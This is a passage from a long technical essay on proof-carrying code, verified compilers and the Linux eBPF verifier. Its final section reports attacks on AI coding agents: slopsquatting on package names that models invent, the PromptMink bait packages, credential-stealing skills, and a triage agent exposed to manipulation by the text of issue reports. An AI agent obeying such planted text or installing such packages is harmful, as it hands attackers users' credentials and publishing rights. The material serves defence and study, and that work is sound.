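Necula and Lee tested eight programs, including three image filters, a sorting routine and a decompression routine from gzip. The proofs were on average 2.5 times as large as the machine code, and general-purpose compression roughly halved their size. Compilation took 72% of the total time and proof search 22%. Generating the verification conditions and checking the proofs took about 3% each, and someone receiving the code would have to repeat only those two steps.

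The programs Touchstone compiled ran about 10% faster than GCC's on average and about 12% slower than those from the processor manufacturer's compiler, although neither of the other compilers checked array bounds. Touchstone removed all such checks in six of the eight programs, but for three of those six the programmer had to add a one-line precondition. Some checks remained in the decompression routine because its array positions depended on the contents of other tables.

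The language lacked floating-point numbers, recursive data structures and function pointers. It also relied on a garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory, and the consumer had to trust that program too.

During development, the certifier exposed many bugs in the compiler. Necula and Lee found only one that it missed, and it missed that one because the wrong output still obeyed the type rules. A saboteur would aim for that kind of output. Thompson's altered login program compares the password with one extra string. That comparison is memory-safe, so a proof of memory safety would not have ruled out his backdoor.

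A stronger policy would. Let *H* be the function that encrypts passwords and stored(*u*) the encrypted password on file for user *u*. The policy could require, for every user *u* and password *p*,

login accepts (*u*, *p*) ⇔ *H*(*p*) = stored(*u*).

The altered login program accepts Thompson's password even for users whose stored password is different, so there is no proof that it accepts only the stored password. Touchstone could not have found that proof by itself for an unaltered login program, because types don't specify which password is correct.

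The consumer could instead demand a proof that the machine code does the same thing as the source code. Necula and Lee asked for less, to keep checking simple. They noted that Cimatti and colleagues had checked full equivalence in 1997, but only for a simple language without loops or function calls. In 2000 Necula extended this method, called translation validation, to many of GCC's optimisations. Translation validation would have exposed the altered login program if the checks covered every step down to the final machine code.

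### Types in assembly language and Java

Greg Morrisett and colleagues found a simpler form for the evidence. In their typed assembly language, each place a program can jump to has a declaration of what the registers must contain on arrival, for instance that register 3 holds the address of a pair of integers. A checker goes through the instructions and confirms that every jump satisfies the declaration at its destination. It needs no separate proof file because it can reconstruct the proof from the types.

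To produce such code, a compiler has to keep type information through all its stages instead of discarding it after checking the source. Appel explained that a program that passes the low-level type check is safe even if an earlier stage of the compiler had a bug. The consumer still trusts the typing rules, the type checker and the assembler that turns the checked text into machine code. Necula and Lee noted that the type system of the time also had trouble with optimisations such as removing the bounds check.

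Java's class files are similar but much more widely used. They contain instructions for a virtual machine, together with the types of every field and method, and a verifier checks the instructions before they run. In his textbook chapter, Necula places this approach at one end of a range, with full proof-carrying code at the other. Sun's version for small devices also required loop invariants in the class file, which made checking simpler and faster. Ordinary Java adopted a similar scheme in 2006, with tables that list the types expected at jump destinations.

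The check takes place before the last translation. Java systems usually compile the verified instructions into machine code while the program runs, so the user still has to trust a compiler, which could contain Thompson's backdoor.

### A false rule in Special J

Special J, Cedilla Systems' certifying compiler for Java, apparently relied on a false rule of the kind Appel had warned about. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League 2002) calls the rule a "faulty axiom" and reports that it went undetected for more than three years.

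The flaw concerned method calls. A Java object contains the address of a table of its methods. To call the method toString on an object *x*, the machine gets the table from *x*, finds the address of toString there, and calls toString with *x* as the argument. The method relies on receiving an object of its own class. Special J's rules also allowed machine code to take the method from *x* and call it with a different object, *y*.

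League showed how to exploit this. Objects of one class contain the address of a list of bytes, and their toString method writes the number 42 into that list. Objects of another class contain an ordinary integer at the same position. If the program takes toString from an object of the first class and calls it with an object of the second, the machine treats the integer as an address and writes there. The attacker chooses the integer, so she can choose where in memory to write.

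A Java compiler that has not been sabotaged never produces such a call, which may explain why testing did not reveal the flaw. But an attacker can write the machine code herself and attach a proof that follows all the published rules.

Hamid, Shao and colleagues (2002), in *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, said the bug would undermine the whole system. They belonged to the same Yale group as League, so this is not independent confirmation, but the reasoning is easy to follow by hand. League (2003), in *Typed compilation of objects*, explained the missing condition, which is that the argument passed to the method must have the same class at run time as the object that supplied the method.

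### Proving the typing rules

Appel's foundational proof-carrying code has no verification-condition generator and does not require trust in typing rules. Anyone who uses a typing rule must prove it from the description of the processor and the axioms of mathematics.

One such rule concerns a pair of values in memory. If *x* is the address of a pair whose parts have types τ₁ and τ₂, then the word at *x* has type τ₁ and the next word has type τ₂. Necula's systems assumed rules of this kind. Appel instead defined a type as a set of values, where a value consists of a memory *m* and an address *x* in it. The rule then becomes a statement about these sets,

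(*m*, *x*) ∈ τ₁ × τ₂ ⇒ (*m*, *m*(*x*)) ∈ τ₁ ∧ (*m*, *m*(*x* + 1)) ∈ τ₂,

and a machine can check its proof. Special J's false rule would not have survived this treatment. On an accurate description of the processor, League's example leads to a forbidden write, so in a consistent logic nobody could prove that the rule guarantees safety.

The difficulty was defining types for realistic languages. An object's methods take an object of the same type as an argument, so a simple definition of that type as a set is circular. Appel and David McAllester solved this by counting steps. A value belongs to a type "for *k* steps" if no program that runs for fewer than *k* instructions can distinguish it from a genuine member. The definition for *k* steps refers only to definitions for fewer steps, so it is not circular.

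A similar problem with data that a program can change held up Appel's group for over a year. By 2001 the group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs. By 2005, according to Appel, they had all the parts of a system that could translate Standard ML programs into code for the SPARC processor, with a proof that the code was memory-safe.

Hamid and colleagues used a more direct method. They defined a machine state as well-formed if it corresponds to a correctly typed program in a small assembly language. They then proved that the starting state is well-formed, that each instruction preserves this property and that every well-formed state obeys the policy. By induction, the program never breaks the policy. Their method avoided the elaborate definitions of types as sets, but the typed language had to match the machine closely, instruction by instruction.

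### CompCert and the Csmith tests

A verified compiler comes with a proof, made once, that it translates every program correctly. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France developed with a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Let *B*(*P*) be the set of possible observable behaviours of program *P*, such as its input, its output and whether it finishes. CompCert's theorem states that if it translates a source program *S* into *C*, and *S* performs no operation that the C language leaves undefined, then

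*B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

If the login program's source has no backdoor, accepting Thompson's secret password is not one of its behaviours, so the theorem rules out his backdoor without a separate policy for that program. The theorem also covers other errors that Touchstone's memory-safety proofs would miss.

Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert with their tool Csmith, which generates random C programs that print a number computed from their variables. If several compilers translate the same program and the compiled programs print different numbers, at least one compiler has a bug. By 2011 the group had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

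They also found errors in CompCert, but outside the part that Leroy had proved correct. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the C text. Others came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in certain instructions. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44,432, which does not fit, and the assembler rejected it. After Leroy's team had fixed the reported errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no other case in which the development version silently generated wrong code. Every other compiler in the study had such bugs in its optimisation stages.

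Random testing is weak evidence about sabotage, because Csmith would almost certainly never generate Thompson's login program. But the results show that the proof removed faults that conventional testing had left in every other compiler tested, and that the remaining faults were in parts the proof did not cover.

### What is left of Thompson's problem

CompCert's proof covers its source code. Its developers translate that source into OCaml and compile it with the OCaml compiler, which could contain Thompson's trick. In 2022 Courant, Lepiller and Scherer created a second way to build the OCaml compiler and used Wheeler's test to show that version 4.07 had no such backdoor. The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, compiled the compiler inside the proof assistant, so their theorem also covers the resulting machine code.

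Proof-carrying code handles Thompson's backdoor more directly, because the proof is about the machine code that the consumer receives. Thompson wrote that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code, and that remains true. But a backdoor inserted by the compiler is in the machine code, so a proof that the code satisfies the right policy has to account for it.

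The checker is still a program that some compiler translated. A modified version of Thompson's compiler could recognise the checker's source and make it accept any proof that contains a secret number. But a checker as small as Appel's is far easier to protect than a C compiler. A consumer could apply Wheeler's test to it, compile it from a small seed, or accept only code that passes two checkers written separately by different people.

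Hardware is harder to deal with. Thompson expected a well-placed bug in microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, to be "almost impossible to detect." Even a machine that nobody has sabotaged can depart from its mathematical description. In 2003 Govindavajhala and Appel heated a computer's memory with a lamp until a stored bit changed, and a Java program that had passed verification used the error to escape Java's protection. The proof of type safety had assumed that memory keeps its contents.

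When a compiler proves its output, users no longer have to trust every compiler in a program's history, as in Thompson's regress, but they still have to trust a small checker, the hardware and the policy. The policy is one line for the login program, but writing one would be the largest part of the work for many other programs.

### Why few producers ship proofs

Hardly any software ships with a full formal proof. Proof size was probably not the main obstacle, since later versions of the technique made the proofs much smaller than the code. Checking the proofs was fast from the beginning.

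Easier methods met much of the demand. Java's verifier checked that programs respected their types without using a general logic, and operating systems and browsers improved their sandboxes. WebAssembly, a format for fast code in web pages that the major browsers adopted in 2017, combines a simple type check with restrictions at run time. A browser maker can impose such a format on everyone. Full proof-carrying code would have required compiler developers to preserve annotations through every optimisation, mainly for other people's benefit.

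Compilers could also prove only limited properties automatically, such as type safety, which prevents many accidental bugs but would not have stopped the npm attacks. Stronger guarantees required someone to write a specification, often help with the proof, and keep both up to date as the program changed. A digital signature takes almost no work by comparison, and users rarely asked for more.

According to Appel, the step-counting method from his project later contributed to systems such as Iris and the Verified Software Toolchain, which researchers use to prove programs correct. Developers usually check those proofs themselves and give their users only the program.

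## Linux kernel extensions and proofs supplied with the program

BPF, the packet-filter system that Necula and Lee used for comparison in 1996, has grown into eBPF, which runs many kinds of small programs inside the Linux kernel. Companies use these programs to direct network traffic, record what processes do and enforce security rules. Each program arrives as bytecode (instructions for a simple virtual machine), and an administrator can load it without restarting the computer.

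Before the kernel accepts a program, its verifier tries to prove that the program accesses only permitted memory and finishes on every input. If the verifier succeeds, the kernel compiles the bytecode into machine code and attaches the result to an event such as the arrival of a packet. LWN quotes Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of BPF, as distinguishing this from a sandbox because the program then runs with "practically no run-time checks".

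In Necula and Lee's design, the code producer supplied the proof. In Linux, the program comes without one, so the code consumer's verifier has to reconstruct from the bytecode why each memory access is safe.

### How the verifier tracks values

The verifier follows the program path by path. For each register, it records a range of possible values and whether each bit must be 0, must be 1 or could be either. If a program reads a byte, which lies between 0 and 255, and uses it as a position in a table of 100 bytes, the verifier rejects the access. If the program first tests whether the byte is below 100, the range shrinks to 0–99 on the path where the test succeeds, and the verifier accepts the access.

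Twenty such tests in a row can create more than a million paths. *Verifier-state pruning in BPF*, an LWN article about a 2025 conference talk, names pruning as the main way to keep the work manageable. The verifier stops checking a path when it reaches an instruction with values that an earlier, successful visit covered. It also has a hard limit and stops after processing one million instructions, as Alden (2025) explains in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*.

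Let *S* be the set of values that a register can really hold at some point in the program, and let *T* be the set that the verifier's records allow. The method is sound if

*S* ⊆ *T*

at every point, because a program that is safe for everything in *T* is then safe for everything that can happen. If *T* is much larger than *S*, the verifier may reject a safe program. If a bug leaves a member of *S* out of *T*, the verifier may accept an unsafe one.

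### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a program that writes two stack traces (lists of the functions a process was executing) into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first trace takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The program puts the second trace directly after it and limits its length to 800 − *u*. The second trace therefore ends no later than

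*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

The verifier keeps one range for the start of the second trace and another for its length, both 0 to 800. The ranges don't record that a late start always goes with a short length, so the verifier computes a maximum sum of 1,600 and rejects the program.

PREVAIL, an alternative verifier that runs outside the kernel, tracks relations between registers. Cai and colleagues consider this kind of analysis too slow for the kernel, and it would also add a lot of code to it.

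Developers find these rejections hard to predict, because a small change by the compiler can make an acceptable program unacceptable. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) reported that developers rewrote their C code or switched off compiler optimisations until the verifier accepted the program. The error messages are little help. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 235 reproduced rejections, notes that a message gives the place where checking stopped, not the earlier place where the verifier lost the fact it needed.

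### Unsafe programs that the verifier accepted

In a history on a personal blog, Voss (2026) lists several bugs in the verifier's arithmetic. A 2017 bug in converting signed numbers to a larger size let a local user gain root (full administrator) access. In 2020 a contestant in the hacking competition Pwn2Own used wrongly computed bounds to break into the kernel. Similar bugs in 2021 let attackers access kernel memory and escape from a container, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. In each case the program could produce a value that the verifier had wrongly ruled out.

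The verifier also changes often. LWN reports that the developer Daniel Xu counted at least 73 bug fixes among the commits between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13 that changed only the verifier's main file. Some of these may not have been fixes for security bugs.

One response is to prove parts of the verifier correct. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, found that some of its range calculations were wrong in isolation, although a later step corrected the results. Agni, a tool from the same group, now checks the range analysis as part of the verifier's automated tests. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, instead propose enforcing the verifier's approximations while the program runs, which would contain the program even if the verifier had made a mistake.

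Linux used to let ordinary users load some kinds of eBPF program, but Voss reports that most distributions now switch this off by default. Loading a program usually requires root or a permission called CAP_BPF. In *KRAKENGUARD*, Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues criticise this permission as too coarse, since anyone who has it can load programs without further restriction.

People therefore disagree about whether the verifier protects against attackers at all. According to a reader's comment on LWN, Starovoitov has written that "cap_bpf is effectively root". On that view, an attacker who can load programs gains little from a verifier bug. But *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) calls the verifier the security boundary for eBPF.

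The restriction limits who can load a program, but an administrator with every permission may still load code written by a stranger. The verifier is then the main check on what that code does inside the kernel. The verifier protects less if the stranger also wrote the tool that loads the code, because that tool runs as root and can do damage without eBPF.

A program that passes the verifier can also be malicious. Patel and colleagues point out that an attacker can misuse eBPF to watch sensitive activity or disrupt the system.

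### The eBPF Certificate Framework

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich set out to reduce the number of safe programs that the verifier rejects. Sun presented the idea in 2024, and their paper on the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, won a best paper award at the SOSP conference in 2025. That November Sun (2025) sent the kernel's developers 17 patches with a long covering message, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. BCF works as follows:

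1. The verifier reaches an operation that it cannot show to be safe. It goes back along the current path to find the instructions that determined the register in question.
2. It goes forward through those instructions again and records each result as an exact formula instead of a range.
3. From these formulas it builds a condition. Let *P* state that execution takes this path, and let *C* state that the operation is safe. The operation is safe if no input makes *P* ∧ ¬*C* true, where ¬ means "not".
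4. The kernel suspends the analysis and sends the condition to a program outside the kernel. There a solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that the condition can never be true.
5. The kernel checks the proof, narrows its ranges accordingly and continues.

The solver does the difficult reasoning, deciding whether a formula about numbers and bits can be true. According to Sun, such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, compared with about 5,000 for the checker. The kernel does not have to trust the solver, and it computes the condition itself, as Necula and Lee's kernel did.

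### An impossible path and a proof of 715 steps

Sun's message includes a tiny program that the verifier wrongly rejects. Instruction 0 fetches a random 32-bit number, *x*. The next six instructions use w1, the lower half of register r1.

| | Instruction | Possible values of w1 | What the verifier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy *x* into w1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | Shift w1 right by 31 places, filling up with copies of the sign bit | 0 or −1 | −1 to 0 |
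| 3 | Combine w1 with −134, keeping only the bits that are 1 in both | 0 or −134 | Three bits are 0, 29 are unknown |
| 4 | Jump away if w1 is greater than −1 | −134 | The sign bit is 1, 28 bits are unknown |
| 5 | Jump away if w1 is not −136 | None | −136 |
| 6 | Copy r2 into r1 | None | r2 has no value, so reject the program |

A computer represents −1 as 32 ones, so combining it with −134 leaves −134. Combining 0 with anything leaves 0. No other value is possible after instruction 3, and the program can never reach instruction 6.

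The verifier loses this fact at instruction 3. After the shift all 32 bits are equal, but the verifier tracks each bit separately. The number −134 has a 0 in three places, which leaves 29 unknown bits. Instruction 4 settles the sign, and the remaining 28 bits allow about 268 million values (2²⁸), although only one is possible. They include −136, which differs from −134 in a single bit. The verifier therefore goes on to instruction 6, where the program reads a register that it never filled.

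With BCF, the kernel records the exact formula

*t* = (*x* ≫ 31) & −134,

where ≫ is the shift and & the bitwise combination. The path requires

*t* ≤ −1 ∧ *t* = −136.

The refutation takes two lines by hand. The first half is false if *t* is 0, and the second is false if *t* is −134. The proof from cvc5 has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long, presumably because it works through individual bits. The program has nine instructions of eight bytes each, so the proof is about 240 times as long as the code. For the two stack traces, 33 steps and 852 bytes are enough.

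Once the checker has accepted the proof, the verifier discards the impossible path and finishes its analysis without finding another fault.

### How many more programs pass

Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs (79%) passed with BCF. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker validated the largest in less than about three seconds. Cai and colleagues measured only 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the proofs they checked inside the kernel. These times do not include the solver's search.

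Starovoitov questioned the variety of the test programs because he found many of the failures similar. Sun replied that 512 of the collection's 1,588 files remained after he removed those that led to the same analysis. Many of the files came from the same source code, compiled with different settings. The 79% is therefore a poor guide to how often BCF would help a developer with a new program. Cai and colleagues later loaded all 1,588 files on a newer kernel with BCF's patches, and 1,226 (77%) passed.

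If a few patterns caused most rejections, the kernel's developers could extend the verifier to recognise them and do without proofs. Starovoitov asked which gaps remained beyond the three in the paper. Sun answered with further cases, including a program that counts system calls in a 501-byte table. It copies the lower half of a number to a second register, checks that the copy is at most 499, and later uses the last nine bits of the original as a position in the table. Nine bits can represent values up to 511, so the verifier rejects the access. The check on the copy rules out everything above 499, but the verifier does not apply that limit to the original.

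In another case, the program continues on one path only if a value is not 6, and later tests whether the same value is 6. A range of 0 to 255 cannot leave out a single number in the middle. Sun suggested that the verifier could split its analysis at the first test, but this would give it more states to explore.

### Faults in the proof checker

BCF adds code to a part of the kernel that already has many bugs. The first of four planned patch sets inserts 2,143 lines, most of them in the verifier. Sun replies that the line count overstates the difficulty, because a new verifier feature can affect every instruction and the pruning of paths, whereas a reader can understand the checker's 50 rules one at a time. In theory two of the rules would be enough, and the others mainly keep proofs short.

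Separate rules are easier to review, but a single false one can still defeat the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. For some steps, it accepted whatever conclusion the proof stated. In proofs for 361 of the test files, 7.2% of the steps went unchecked in this way, although the proofs were honest. Other bugs let the checker read or write invalid memory.

One false rule concerned products. It let a proof replace the comparison

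*y* · *a* < *x* · *a*

with the statement that *y* ≠ *x*, *a* ≠ 0, and *y* < *x* exactly when *a* > 0. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But an 8-bit signed number can only range from −128 to 127, and larger results wrap around. If *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the product 128 becomes −128. The comparison −128 < 0 is true, although *y* is greater than *x* and *a* is positive.

A proof can derive anything from this contradiction. Cai and colleagues forged a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every condition, including plainly satisfiable ones. A kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forgeries. Special J, the certifying compiler for Java, had failed in much the same way.

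They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved with the proof assistant Lean that it accepts a proof only if the kernel's condition can never be true. They also proved that its C code handles memory correctly and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the input. Keel returned the same result as BCF's checker on all 1,588 files, rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast. The two proofs that connect the C code to its specification are about 65,000 lines long, but the kernel does not have to contain them.

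Keel's guarantee starts from the condition that the verifier supplies, which may be wrong. BCF requests a proof only when the verifier would otherwise reject a program, so if a bug makes the verifier accept an unsafe access, BCF doesn't request one. BCF therefore helps with safe programs that Linux rejects, but does not fix the errors behind the attacks of 2017 to 2021.

### Moving the whole search out of the kernel

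A more radical design, which Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2021 as Exoverifier, replaces the verifier's search with a proof of the whole program's safety. The kernel's part would consist of a specification of safe programs and a checker for Lean's logic, which they wanted to keep unchanged. Applications could then find proofs by any method, and a bug in that method could not endanger the kernel.

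They worked on two automatic methods. One tracked ranges and bits as the existing verifier does, but also produced a proof as it went. The other turned the program into logical constraints for a solver. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large and the project ended.

In *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the programmer adds annotations to her C code, and a verifier outside the kernel uses them to prove the code correct. A compiler then translates the code and annotations into bytecode, so that a small checker can confirm the result. Touchstone's compiler passed on loop invariants for the same reason. Wu and colleagues report that VEP overcomes limitations of both the Linux verifier and PREVAIL, but its users have to write annotations that ordinary eBPF does not require. VeRefine, which Hamza and Zavalia (2025) present in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for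 Verifying eBPF Programs*, is meant to avoid this work by inferring the evidence from types.

In a proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich describe a design that also leaves the search for a proof to software outside the kernel. A generator looks for facts about the program, such as loop invariants and limits on pointers, and a solver helps to prove them. The kernel's checker accepts a fixed set of reasoning steps made for eBPF, rather than a general logic like Exoverifier's. The design doesn't use annotations in the source code.

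Consider a loop that reads a packet byte by byte. Let *s* be the packet's start, *e* its end, *i* the loop counter and *p* the address of the next byte. A certificate could supply the invariant

*p* = *s* + *i* ∧ *p* ≤ *e*.

The checker goes through the loop body once to confirm the invariant, while the current verifier may have to go through it many times.

Fink reports that checking seems to work particularly well on larger programs, but the prototype handles only a subset of eBPF and the results are preliminary. If the generator fails, it may be able to show the developer whether her program is unsafe or an invariant is missing, which would improve on the error messages that Zheng and colleagues studied.

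### A safety policy that changes with the kernel

The policy for packet filters in 1996 could be short because a filter called no other functions. An eBPF program calls many kernel functions, and the policy has to describe each one. For example, to prove that the program with two stack traces is safe, the generator has to rely on a rule that the trace function writes no more bytes than the caller allows and returns either the number written or an error code.

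According to Fink, a central problem is defining a policy that the proof generator and checker can share. The policy would have to cover instructions, kernel functions, the data each kind of program receives, pointers, and resources such as locks, and it would have to change with the kernel. If a new kernel altered the stack-trace function, an old proof could rest on a rule that was no longer true. The producer would then need to generate a new proof, and a program distributed to many machines might need several.

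Nelson and colleagues' plan to freeze the kernel's side would be easier to carry out for the rules on instructions than for the rules on functions, because kernel developers keep adding functions. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that some of these functions exist to get around the verifier's limits and also bypass its guarantees. A proof that a program calls such a function correctly does not show that the function itself is safe.

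BCF largely avoids the problem of sharing a policy, because the kernel generates each condition from its own current rules when the program is loaded, and the solver only has to prove it. However, someone has to run the solver at that moment. Cai and Nagarakatte have also developed Proof-Carrying BPF, in which a compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and stores all the proofs in the program's file. This is closer to the original idea of proof-carrying code, but the copy presumably has to match the kernel that will receive the program.

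All of these designs check bytecode, whereas Necula and Lee's proofs covered the final machine code. As with Java, a bug in the compiler that then translates the bytecode could make an accepted program unsafe. The present verifier already has this gap, and other researchers have worked on proving these compilers correct. Fink lists the relationship between the checked bytecode and the final machine code among the questions for the kernel's developers.

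Some developers would rather avoid the verifier's rules altogether. Rex, by Jia and colleagues, requires extensions to be written in the safe part of the programming language Rust and enforces properties such as termination at run time. *Slaying the BPF Verifier* (Gattani, 2026) proposes a version that moves more of the checks to compile time. Cai and colleagues object that the kernel then has to trust Rust's supporting code, which a proof checker would not require.

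### Whether Linux has adopted supplied proofs

There is no sign that Linux has merged BCF. Sun labelled the patches a request for comments, and Starovoitov opened his reply with "This is not a review yet." A copy of the thread from February 2026 contains Starovoitov's questions and Sun's answers but no decision. Even if the developers accept the patches, only privileged users could use BCF at first.

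BPF's core developers met in Zagreb in May 2026. The agenda published by bpfconf (2026) lists sessions on better handling of loops and impossible branches in the existing verifier, and one on signing BPF programs, but none on BCF or on proofs from outside the kernel. In November Cai and colleagues still had to add BCF's patches to a test version of Linux 6.19 before they could try Keel.

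## AI agents that install and publish code

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, installs, runs and publishes code with little supervision. It can decide which program to load into a Linux kernel or which package to add to a project, decisions a person usually makes. If asked to add a payment page, it may choose a dependency, install it with its user's permissions, write the code that calls it and submit the result to the project's repository. The agent is a code consumer when it installs the package and becomes a code producer when it submits its own code. Anyone who can influence what the agent reads while it works may also influence the code it publishes.

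### Package names that models invent

Coding agents rely on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations, so they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If nobody has registered the package name, the installation fails and does little harm. But anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, so an attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one of them and wait for an agent to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

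*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write a total of 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some of the tasks came from the question site Stack Overflow, and another model wrote others from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the samples and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They compared 2.23 million names with lists of every package in the two languages' registries in January 2024, and 440,445 of the names (19.7%) matched no package.

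Rates varied widely around that average. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of their package names, and the 13 open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An attacker needs package names that models invent repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking the questions that victims are likely to ask. She also has to guess which model they use, because 81% of the distinct names came from only one of the models.

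In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The table shows the percentage of all package mentions that named invented packages.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
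| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, and DeepSeek's open model is no longer an outlier. The comparison is loose because Churilov read the names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for a list. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. He tested models answering from memory, but an agent that can search the registry might do better.

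Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which were too high because Churilov had counted many correct imports as inventions when the import name differed from the package name. For example, a Python programmer installs scikit-image but writes "import skimage". An agent can confuse the two names and try to install skimage. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) lists skimage among the names on PyPI that its detection tool flagged as suspicious lookalikes.

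All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. If the registered names turn up as often as the other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 pointed to a name that was later registered. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

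Smaller models, which people run on their own computers, still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented an average of 24.7% of their Python package names. Giving the models retrieved information before they answered reduced this to 11.5%.

Checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. A consumer can instead require a proof that the package performs only operations on a permitted list. An attacker's package would then either lack a valid proof or be unable to do anything off the list. The proof would not, however, show that the package is the one the developer needed.

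### PromptMink

Slopsquatting depends on a model's mistake, but the attackers behind the PromptMink campaign offered packages that existed and looked useful. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes how they used two kinds of package. The first kind was bait, such as @solana-launchpad/sdk, which provided cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. It had many ordinary dependencies, along with a small package that was presented as a data validator but sent files containing passwords and keys to the attackers.

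npm removed the first of these small packages on 7 October 2025. The same day, the attackers republished the code as @validate-sdk/v2 and made the bait package depend on it, and the bait package kept its good reputation. Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions in seven months. The company attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because the servers and targets resemble those of the group's earlier campaigns.

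On 28 February 2026, a commit added the bait as a dependency to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency autonomously. The commit listed Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as co-author. Anyone who ran the program with that dependency risked giving the attackers access to their wallet.

Pezo believes that the attackers were mainly after coding agents, because the documentation praised the packages so lavishly. He found two cases of agents using the bait. The evidence for one is a co-author line. The other was a bot called Zora, which wrote in January on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, that the package had a function it needed. Two cases are weak evidence for his claim that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people. The co-author line doesn't show who chose the dependency, and the human developer may have asked for it by name.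 I think his point about testing is stronger. An attacker can test her documentation on the same model that her victims use, as often as she likes, before she publishes anything.

As with flatmap-stream, a policy that denied such packages access to files and the network would have excluded @validate-sdk/v2, however persuasive its documentation was. The consumer would have had to apply the policy to transitive dependencies too, because the bait package contained no malicious code. The trading program needs both the wallet's keys and the network, so its policy would have to specify where the program may send the keys.

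### Malicious skills

A skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published on 7 August 2026, describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until many people had installed them. Then they added instructions to steal login credentials.

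One family of skills was installed more than 1.7 million times. The number of users may differ, and Zenity could not say how many lost anything. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills from circulation, but copies stay on users' machines until users delete them.

Pinning a skill to a reviewed version would have blocked the later change, as it would have with event-stream. But unlike an npm package, a skill can do harm through an English sentence. Necula and Lee could prove properties of a packet filter because every machine instruction has an exact meaning. The effect of an English sentence depends on the model that reads it, so a proof can cover the scripts in a skill but not the prose. To guard against harmful prose, the consumer has to limit what the agent can do, for instance by running it where it cannot reach the credentials.

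### The Cline release

An agent can also give an attacker a way into a software publisher. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that strangers filed on GitHub. In February 2026 a security researcher warned that the text of a report could manipulate this agent and put the project's publishing credentials at risk. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. This version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who updated before the developers withdrew it hours later. OpenClaw is legitimate, but the attacker could have installed any program this way.

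The sorting agent did not have to write any malicious code for this to happen. The danger came from letting a program that reads strangers' messages work too close to the release process. The property that would have excluded it resembles the rule that test files must not influence the XZ library. Let release(*s*, *b*) be the package that results from the approved source code *s* when the reports contain the text *b*. The requirement is

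release(*s*, *b*) = release(*s*, *b*′)

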